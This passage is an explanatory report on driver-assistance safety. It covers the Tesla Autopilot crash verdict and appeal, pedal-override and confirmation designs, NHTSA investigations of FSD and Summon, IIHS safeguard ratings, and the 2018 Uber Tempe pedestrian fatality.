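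Moore argued that Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after each lockout. He reasoned that McGee would then either have been without Autopilot on the day of the crash or have paid more attention to avoid losing it. Moore's evidence was thin, because it included informal conversations with Tesla owners that he called an empirical study. The judge still let the jury hear this opinion, and noted that Tesla had since introduced a similar suspension. She excluded his opinions that Tesla had trained its customers too little and that using unfinished "beta" software was a defect, because he had not explained how he reached them.

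The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's marketing. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that drivers are not in control. The agency also found that the system's checks on drivers were too weak for the amount of control the system took over.

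How much the marketing affected McGee is unclear. There is no evidence that he saw the commercial, and he didn't think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, conceded that she had no data showing that the name confused users. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, a worrying minority for a system that needs constant supervision.

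Before the trial, Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life", as Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) reported. Tesla responded that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million for their pain and suffering, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and put Angulo's damages at $70 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $19.5 million for her estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

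According to a comment from Marquette University Law School, the verdict is a sign that the jury accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and weak checks on the driver's attention. That is plausible, but the 33% is a judgment about responsibility, not a measure of how much any one design feature raised the risk of a crash.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, filed a brief against the punitive damages. It argued that punitive damages require outrageous conduct, but the plaintiffs had tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. It also argued that Tesla's conduct was not outrageous because the company had met industry standards and kept improving its warnings.

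Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry dates from July 2026.

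### Three ways to treat a pressed accelerator

One alternative to Tesla's design is to end all assistance as soon as the driver presses the accelerator. Openpilot, open-source driver assistance software from comma.ai, has a setting for this. When the setting is off, openpilot continues to steer while the driver controls the speed.

Ending all assistance removes the confusion about what the car is still doing. But a driver who only wants a little more speed must suddenly steer too, perhaps in the middle of a bend, and one who doesn't notice the change will drift out of the lane. If Autosteer had switched off while McGee was feeling for his phone, the car might have left a dark road that had drop-offs in places. However, the braking message shows that he was already overriding the cruise control more than a minute before the crash, so with this design he would probably have been steering for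 some time before he dropped the phone, and might have been less willing to reach for it.

In 2019, Tesla's system kept steering and showed a warning when the driver overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. This suits short presses, such as when a driver speeds up briefly to let someone merge behind. But a press lasting a minute got the same single silent message as one lasting six seconds. A manufacturer could have the car repeat the warning with a sound, or gradually stop steering if the driver keeps overriding the cruise control. If a camera shows that the driver is looking elsewhere, the car could also stop treating a pressed accelerator as a sign that the driver is in charge. The 2019 system couldn't do the last of these because it checked attention by measuring force on the steering wheel.

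A third option is for the car to ignore the pedal when the driver's input is implausible. Existing AEB rules are cautious about this. UN Regulation 152, which covers AEB in cars, permits designs that let the driver interrupt emergency braking with an action that shows awareness of the emergency, and gives flooring the accelerator as an example. This protects a driver who needs to accelerate out of danger. By the regulation's standard, light pressure like McGee's is poor evidence that a driver has seen the hazard.

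However, people also press the accelerator lightly in normal driving, so software could not have identified McGee's input as a mistake from the pedal position alone. It would also have had to detect the stop sign, the end of the road and the parked Tahoe reliably enough to justify braking against the driver's apparent wishes. The Chamber of Commerce's warning about false braking applies most strongly here.

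### Pressing the wrong pedal

McGee meant to press the accelerator, but some drivers press it when they mean to brake. A driver who makes this mistake may press harder when the car unexpectedly accelerates. If the accelerator always takes precedence, the car will speed up even though the driver is trying to stop.

A pressed accelerator can be hard to interpret even after a crash, as one in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer Level 2 system, drove straight off the end of a residential street into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph (48 km/h) zone.

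According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), these findings suggest that the software was not to blame. However, the driver had told police that he passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. His phone also contained searches about the system not being aggressive enough. In a post quoted in Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash.

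An accelerator reading of 100% could come from a driver who was speeding deliberately, had lost consciousness or had pressed the wrong pedal. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has yet to determine the cause. The data do show that pressing the pedal all the way fully overrode the automation and took the car to more than twice the speed limit on a street that ended in front of houses.

UN Regulation 175, on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error, reverses the usual order of precedence by limiting what the driver can command. These systems use sensors to detect an obstacle close to the car, and they limit power if the driver stamps on the accelerator. The regulation came into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175*. The regulation lets authorities approve such systems under common rules, but each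 country decides whether to make them compulsory.

The UN's rules on pedal error originally applied only to passenger cars with automatic transmission. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* attributes this to British crash data, in which seven out of eight pedal errors involved automatics, even though manual cars have long been common in Britain. The UN's regional commission for Europe, which oversees the rules, expects more of these accidents as populations age and more people buy automatics. From 11 January 2026, the rules also cover light goods vehicles (category N1) and include performance requirements for additional scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* reports that a separate group is working on a Global Technical Regulation on the subject and scheduled its third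 session for May 2026.

Pedal error control would probably not have helped in Key Largo, where the driver was pressing lightly and the car was already travelling fast. It is mainly useful in places such as car parks, where a car starts close to a wall or another vehicle and there is seldom a good reason to floor the accelerator. In Katy the press was extreme enough to look like an error, but the street ahead may have been clear when the driver began to accelerate. A system that detects only nearby obstacles would then not have intervened until the car was going too fast to stop.

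## Pressing a pedal or holding a button before the car may move

At Key Largo, pressing the accelerator suspended the car's control of its speed. In 2020 Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control feature let drivers press the same pedal briefly to give the car permission to drive through a junction. This is a clear example of a confirmation requirement, because the car could cross the junction by itself but stopped unless the driver agreed.

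### Slowing for green lights

The feature worked with Autopilot's cruise control and Autosteer. According to a leaked extract from the manual, which Electrek (2020) published, the sequence was as follows:

1. The car detects a traffic light, stop sign or road marking ahead and shows a message on the touchscreen.
2. It slows down, even if the light is green, and displays a red line where it will stop.
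3. The driver presses the gear lever or briefly presses the accelerator.
4. The red line turns grey, and the car crosses the junction and returns to its set speed.

If the driver did nothing, the car stopped at the red line. According to the release notes that InsideEVs reproduced, it also slowed for blinking yellow lights and for lights that were off. Even after the driver had given permission to continue, the car might stop and wait for another press if the light changed before the car reached the junction, according to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual. The feature did not make turns.

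The requirement changed which mistakes could cause a crash. If the car mistook a red light for a green one, it still wouldn't cross unless the driver gave permission. When a driver only supervises, the same mistake takes the car into the junction unless the driver brakes in time. Either way, the chance of running the light is

P = m·h

where m is the chance that the car misreads the light and h the chance that the driver then fails to prevent the error. With a confirmation requirement, h is the chance that the driver gives permission at a red light. Under supervision alone, it is the chance that the driver brakes too late or not at all. Withholding permission takes no reaction time, so h should be lower with the requirement, as long as drivers look at the light before they press.

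However, the requirement gives no protection when the car fails to detect a light, because the car then neither slows nor prompts the driver. A driver who has got used to the prompt might take its absence to mean that there is nothing to stop for.

The requirement caused a lot of needless slowing. Tesla warned owners that stopping at a green light might confuse other drivers, and that the car might slow unexpectedly because it had detected a light or sign that wasn't there. The danger depends mainly on how hard the car brakes. If a car travelling at 72 km/h (45 mph) slows at a gentle 2 m/s² for a green light, a driver two seconds behind has just over five seconds to start braking firmly, at 7 m/s², and still avoid a collision. That is enough time for almost anyone watching the road, but not for someone reading a text message.

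A related NHTSA investigation also suggests that the risk is modest. In July 2026 the agency closed its investigation of unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That investigation wasn't about stops at green lights, which last longer and happen where other drivers expect traffic to keep moving. Still, a needless stop is usually much less serious than driving through a red light into crossing traffic.

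Using the accelerator to confirm has two drawbacks. A short press gives permission, but a longer one overrides the cruise control, as it did for George McGee. Confirming this way also puts the driver's foot on the accelerator just as the car enters a junction, where the driver may suddenly need the brake. Using the gear lever to confirm avoids both problems.

### How Tesla relaxed the requirement

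Tesla soon required drivers to confirm less often. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) reported that, under a revised manual in June 2020, cars in the United States would continue through a green light without confirmation if they were following another car that didn't stop. The conditions Teslarati quotes required the car to detect the driver's hands on the wheel, and the driver still had to confirm if there was no car in front. Another version of the manual, for the Model 3, also excludes turning lanes from this change.

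This was a sensible place to start because a car ahead driving through is some evidence that the light is green, so the system no longer relied only on its own cameras. But that evidence is weakest as the light changes, when the driver in front may be hurrying through. Having hands on the wheel also doesn't show that the person in the driver's seat has looked at the light.

Electrek compared the rollout to that of Autopilot's automatic lane changes, which also needed the driver's confirmation at first. In both cases Tesla treated confirmation as a temporary precaution for a new feature. Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable Level 2 system, drives through junctions, including turns, without waiting for permission. The driver no longer approves each move but has to intervene if the system makes a bad one.

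### The investigation of FSD at red lights

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. The table shows the main types of violation. Some complaints described several, so the rows overlap.

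| Alleged behaviour | Makers' crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, or failing to stop properly at, a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turning lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Manufacturers must file these crash reports under a federal order that covers certain crashes in which a driver assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In all six red-light cases, the Tesla entered the junction and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

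In at least some of the cases, the car apparently stopped completely and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. This is particularly hard to supervise, because a driver whose car has stopped properly has little reason to expect it to set off. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², a driver who brakes firmly after 1.5 seconds stops it within about 3 m, but one who takes 2.5 seconds to brake needs about 8 m, which could leave the front of the car in the path of crossing traffic.

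NHTSA is therefore asking whether some of FSD's moves "forestall the driver's supervision" when the driver doesn't expect them. In a December 2025 letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, the agency asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the car read the signal, its warnings and the driver's inputs. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The letter covers Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, among other features.

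Tesla was slow to provide the data. In NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company said staff still had to check 8,313 records by hand. They came from a keyword search that also returned many unrelated items, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. A second extension moved the deadline for crash video and vehicle data to 9 March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). At the start of September the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA defect investigation, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

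In these incidents, cars on public roads set off while the light was red, which is the error a confirmation requirement guards against. A car that had to wait for a press would have stayed at the light unless the driver pressed by mistake. The requirement would not have prevented most of the other violations. For example, a driver who lets the car through a junction hasn't checked which lane it will turn into.

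The investigation can't show how much risk Tesla added by removing the confirmation. FSD handles turns and city streets that the 2020 feature did not, so the two systems differ in much more than the confirmation. The number of reports also depends on which drivers complain. A driver who brakes in time may never tell NHTSA, and people rarely report an unnecessary stop at a green light. One Houston driver did complain to the agency that FSD was "proceeding through red lights and stopping at green lights", according to Carrier Management (2025).

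A fair comparison would need the number of red lights cars approached with each system and the number they ran. NHTSA asked Tesla for miles driven with FSD on and off, which would help, although motorway miles provide little evidence of how cars behave at junctions. Tesla publishes its own safety figures, but Senator Markey's office called them misleading and incomplete in a June 2026 letter, citing a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

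Secrecy also makes individual crashes hard to use as evidence. Stephen Field, aged 82, died in July 2025 when a Tesla Model 3 drove past a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit his car. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that driver assistance was on, but redacted parts of its report. The public can't tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, and so whether it was supposed to stop by itself. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with three other deaths.

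### Moving only while someone holds a button

Some parking functions require the driver's continuous permission. The driver stands outside the car and holds a button on a phone or key while the car moves, and letting go stops it. Train drivers have long used a similar device, the dead man's handle, which stops the train if the driver collapses.

In Europe, UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires the driver to keep holding a control during remote-controlled parking. The remote control must be within 6 m of the car, and the car may travel at no more than 10 km/h (6 mph). If the driver lets go, moves out of range or loses the connection, the car must stop immediately. At this short range, the driver can usually see the car and much of its surroundings, though not always the far side.

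With Tesla's more ambitious Actually Smart Summon, sold in the United States, the car finds its own way through a car park while the user watches from a distance or through the phone app. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2025 after an owner's complaint and three crashes reported in the media. In all four cases the car had failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle, according to Fortune (2025).

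NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026. Its *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but no injuries. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards. Users had started millions of Summon sessions, so even if there were only two million, fewer than one in 12,000 led to a reported incident, though owners probably didn't report every scrape. NHTSA cited the low number and severity of the incidents and noted that Tesla had issued six software updates, but it did not rule out a safety defect.

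Most of the impacts came early in a session, often when the user lacked a full view around the car. Releasing the button didn't help because a car can hit a nearby object before the user reacts. For example, a car that starts reversing half a metre from a bollard and accelerates at 1 m/s² hits it after one second, at 3.6 km/h. That is too soon for a user who takes a second to notice the danger and lift a thumb, and any delay in the phone connection leaves even less time. At the European limit of 10 km/h, with the same one-second reaction and firm braking, the car needs 3.3 m to stop.

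Slow reactions don't explain every case. In two crashes, snow covered the forward cameras. The app's video showed that something was blocking the view, but the users let the car continue until it hit parked vehicles. In another incident, a user didn't stop the car before it hit the arm of a gate. Users can keep holding the button while looking at something else or trusting the car to handle the situation. Holding the button is useful proof that somebody is there and conscious, but not that they are checking the car's path.

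The low speed probably did more than the button to prevent injuries. A car moving at 5 km/h has one hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. Stopping the car when the user lets go of the button still helps with dangers that develop slowly, such as a child walking towards the car from a distance. The car has to detect closer obstacles itself, such as a bollard half a metre away.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

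American rules don't require drivers to confirm lane changes or restarts, but IIHS has encouraged makers to require it. It rates the safeguards in partial automation systems by testing how they monitor drivers, respond to inattention and keep drivers involved. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only one of 14 systems was rated acceptable, while two were rated marginal and 11 poor.

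Three of the criteria concern what the driver must do or remain free to do. The table shows how the systems performed in that first round in March 2024.

| Criterion | Results |
|---|---|
| The driver starts or confirms every lane change | GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's FSD changed lanes without any driver input |
| After a complete stop in traffic, cruise control restarts by itself only if the driver is watching the road and the stop has lasted two minutes or less | Seven systems met both conditions; BMW's and both of Tesla's met neither |
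| Lane centring stays on when the driver steers within the lane | Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched it off |

As a compromise, the restart rule lets a car in a stop-start queue move off without a press from the driver if the stop was short and the driver is watching the road. Otherwise, the car has to wait for the driver to press something. This makes sense because a driver who has been stationary for several minutes may well have picked up a phone, and somebody may have stepped between the cars. A similar rule for traffic lights would avoid the pointless slowing of Tesla's 2020 design while still guarding against a car that sets off at red.

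IIHS reasons that drivers who are physically involved in driving are more likely to stay mentally engaged. The Leeds experiment supports this for steering. But pressing the indicator stalk every few minutes is more like controlling the speed on an open road, which did less to hold drivers' attention. So having to confirm lane changes may ensure that drivers look before each one without keeping them attentive in between. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in Europe, also distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those the system starts itself.

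The ratings don't show whether confirmations prevent crashes, because IIHS tested only whether the safeguards were present. Volvo's system met both restart conditions but was still rated poor overall, partly because drivers could use it with lane departure prevention switched off. Super Cruise changed lanes by itself but was the only system to meet every requirement for dealing with an unresponsive driver. The results are also more than two years old, and some makers were already changing their software when IIHS published them.

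### Whether drivers stop thinking about the button

A common objection is that people who have to confirm something many times a day stop thinking about it. This objection applies especially to Tesla's 2020 design. A driver who passes 20 traffic lights a day would give permission about 600 times a month, often at plainly green lights. If the car misread one red light in a thousand, and half the lights were red when the car arrived, the driver would encounter a misreading about once every hundred days. (These rates are invented for illustration.) By then, the driver could be confirming out of habit as soon as the message appears, before looking up.

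Some evidence suggests that people treat safeguards this way. McGee repeatedly got round Autopilot's lockouts, and the Summon users in the snow didn't stop their cars. But these are only a few people, and none was confirming an individual move at a junction. A proper test would have people use a system for weeks, then have it propose a plainly unsafe move and record how many agreed. It would compare them with drivers who only supervised the same system.

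Even if the objection is right, a habitual press still helps in two ways. A driver who is asleep or unconscious doesn't press, so the car doesn't move. And a driver who has just pressed knows that the car is about to move, whereas some of the FSD drivers apparently had no warning that their cars would pull away at a red light. But a driver who presses out of habit doesn't check whether the move is safe, and that check is the main reason for requiring the press.

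Asking less often should help, since a rare request is harder to answer without thinking. A camera that tracks where the driver is looking could also help, by letting the car ignore a press from someone who hadn't looked at the road in the previous second or two, and wait for another. That would catch a driver who presses while reading a message, but not one who looks straight at a red light and presses anyway.

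## The 2018 Tempe crash: emergency braking left to the human

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h) delayed braking for one second, partly to give the person on board time to take over. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental ADS. On routes Uber had mapped in advance, the software steered, accelerated and did the ordinary braking. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video.

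### The last six seconds

| Time before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | 44 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; class: unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 | Class: vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 | Class: vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
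| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 | Class switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 | Class: bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 | Class: bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 | Class: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 | Class: bicycle, in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
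| About 1 s | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the system off |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 | Vasquez brakes |

The car was slowing slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The data don't show whether the gradual slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact had begun by the time Vasquez took the wheel.

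The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software did not correctly predict her path. It gave each object a class, and gave most classes a likely goal, such as travelling along the lane. It then predicted the object's path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which would have shown Herzberg moving steadily across the road. Without them, it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along her lane.

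Uber's software never classed her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only if it had continuously classed them as pedestrians and measured their movement. Yet Uber expected people to cross between junctions. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber trained operators for this situation with motorised dummies, but hadn't prepared the software to handle it.

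### How Uber limited the braking

The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which the braking builds up. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In an emergency, the system worked as follows:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but the system gave no alert.
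2. If the danger remained and braking within both limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The NTSB's final report shows that Uber's own software could brake fairly hard in some emergencies. Uber left the operator to do any braking in the first second, any braking above 7 m/s², and hard braking to soften a crash that the car could no longer avoid. Fortune (2018) gave a simpler account based on the NTSB's preliminary findings, reporting that Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene. The NTSB also found that the car alerted the operator only at the end of the one-second delay, not during it as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving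 Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber used the delay because it was concerned that the software would detect hazards that weren't there and make "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". Uber's record gives some support to the worry that needless braking leads to rear-end crashes. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

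Ride comfort may also have been a factor. Streetsblog California (2018) relayed a report, based on two anonymous sources at Uber, that the company had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cited the journalist Timothy Lee's explanation that cautious software is safer but makes the ride less comfortable, because it brakes more often when it doesn't need to.

The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking may be reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make mistakes. It objected to combining that pause with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The objection seems right, because the risk of false alarms is a reason to check a hazard before braking, but in Tempe the software had already checked for a full second and still predicted a collision.

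### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

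Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear of it. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at the edge of the system's range, since pedestrian detection worked only up to 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The standard car would probably have done better that night than the experimental one Uber had built from it.

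### What earlier or harder braking would have achieved

The table uses the stopping-distance formula to estimate what braking at each moment could have done. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road, and the table compares this with Uber's cap of 7 m/s². The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact are the NTSB's, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds. The estimates assume no reaction time and brakes that reach full force at once.

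| Braking begins | Distance left | At 7 m/s² | At 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s: first detection | 107 m | Stops 79 m short | Stops 85 m short |
| 3.9 s: Herzberg enters the next lane | 74 m | Stops 45 m short | Stops 52 m short |
| 2.6 s: first classed as a bicycle | 50 m | Stops 21 m short | Stops 28 m short |
| 1.5 s: partly in the car's lane | 28 m | Stops less than 1 m short | Stops 7 m short |
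| 1.2 s: emergency recognised | 22 m | Hits her at 17 mph (28 km/h) | Stops about 2 m short |
| 0.2 s: suppression ends | 4 m | Hits her at 37 mph (60 km/h) | Hits her at 36 mph (58 km/h) |

Better prediction would have prevented the crash even with Uber's limits in place. The jerk limit made the braking build up slowly, so the car needed about 42 m to stop rather than 29 m. It was still 42 m from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. The software therefore had more than three seconds after first detecting Herzberg to recognise the danger and stop the car within its limits. The one-second delay would not have applied, because a stop within the limits did not count as an emergency.

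Relaxing the limits would have helped less if the software had still recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would have calculated that it could not avoid the crash and slowed gently. If Uber had kept the delay but let the car brake hard to soften a crash, only 0.2 seconds would have remained for braking. With both changes, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph (48 km/h) because of the jerk limit.

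With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have fallen to about 23 mph (37 km/h). If the car had braked as hard as the road allowed, taking half a second to reach full braking, it would have been going about 17 mph (27 km/h). A car at 17 mph has about a fifth of the energy it has at 39 mph, so Herzberg would have had a much better chance of surviving. The car would also have reached her a fraction of a second later, which might have let her get clear.

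On these figures, poor prediction caused the crash and the limits on braking made it much more severe. But Uber limited the braking because it didn't trust the software to assess hazards correctly, so the two factors are hard to separate completely.

### What the operator was doing

The car spent about 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34% of that moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on an earlier lap, along the stretch of road where the car later crashed. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

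Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet for reporting events, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later claimed in court that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played, according to Fox News (2023). What she was looking at affects how much blame she deserves, especially if it was a work app, but it makes little difference to her chance of seeing Herzberg.

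A camera recorded the operator, so Uber could have found out how she drove. But the company rarely reviewed such videos, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked hers. Its infrequent checks, usually made after someone reported a problem, caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried a second operator, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the driver more to do and took away someone who could spot a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road.

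The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

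Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticises the NTSB for leaving the driving system out of the contributing factors, pointing out that the software took more than four seconds to recognise the danger and then waited another second by design. The criticism is fair for the statement of probable cause, which covers the software's faults only indirectly, as poor risk assessment. But the NTSB does address them in its separate findings, where it criticises the failure to manage the system's known limitations, the design that prevented hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and the decision to switch off the Volvo's AEB without fully replacing it.

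### Would an attentive operator have been enough?

Uber assumed that a trained operator watching the road would see a hazard and brake. In this crash, such an operator probably would have done so. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of when the car first detected the pedestrian. The car was still on a bend when it detected her, and drivers on a bend tend to look along their own lane, so the NTSB also counted from the start of the straight, which left 1.9 seconds to brake.

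These figures seem cautious. The NTSB appears to have compared the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop with the time to impact at a steady speed, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time. By the formula, a driver has about 4.3 seconds to react from the first detection, or 2.6 seconds from the start of the straight, less a little for the brakes to build up, which is enough for most people who are watching the road.

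Visibility would not have been a serious obstacle either, since the streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked the view. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so someone driving at 45 mph would probably have noticed Herzberg from a shorter distance.

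However, even an attentive operator faced a difficult decision. The car normally braked by itself, and Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. The car would have travelled 20 m for each second an operator waited to see whether it was slowing. It gave no sign that it had suppressed its brakes. An operator who took one second to react from the start of the suppression would have reached the brake 0.2 seconds before impact. The delay was therefore useful only to an operator who was already about to brake.

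Training also doesn't keep people attentive for months. Vasquez had completed a three-week course and driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had never received a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her overall performance in late 2017. The NTSB summarised research from fields such as aviation and air traffic control and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task" of watching automation for failures. People are worse at detecting rare failures, so an operator may become less reliable as the system improves. The Leeds drivers likewise turned to the DVD once the car controlled its own steering and speed.

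Vasquez's behaviour arguably went well beyond a wandering mind. The show was already streaming before the car reached the public road, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone. Complacency may explain why this felt safe to her, but it doesn't excuse it. A company designing a test programme, though, needs to consider how often operators will stop watching, whatever the reason, and Uber already had 18 examples. A camera that sounded an alert whenever the operator looked away for more than a few seconds would have gone off many times before the car reached Herzberg.

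### Arizona's rules and the prosecution

Arizona required very little of Uber. A 2015 executive order allowed companies to test automated vehicles as long as someone, on board or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing with nobody on board to submit a written statement that their vehicles met certain conditions. Companies with an operator on board were exempt, so Uber submitted nothing. The state didn't check whether operators were paying attention. Uber also broke no federal standard by switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, since none required it.

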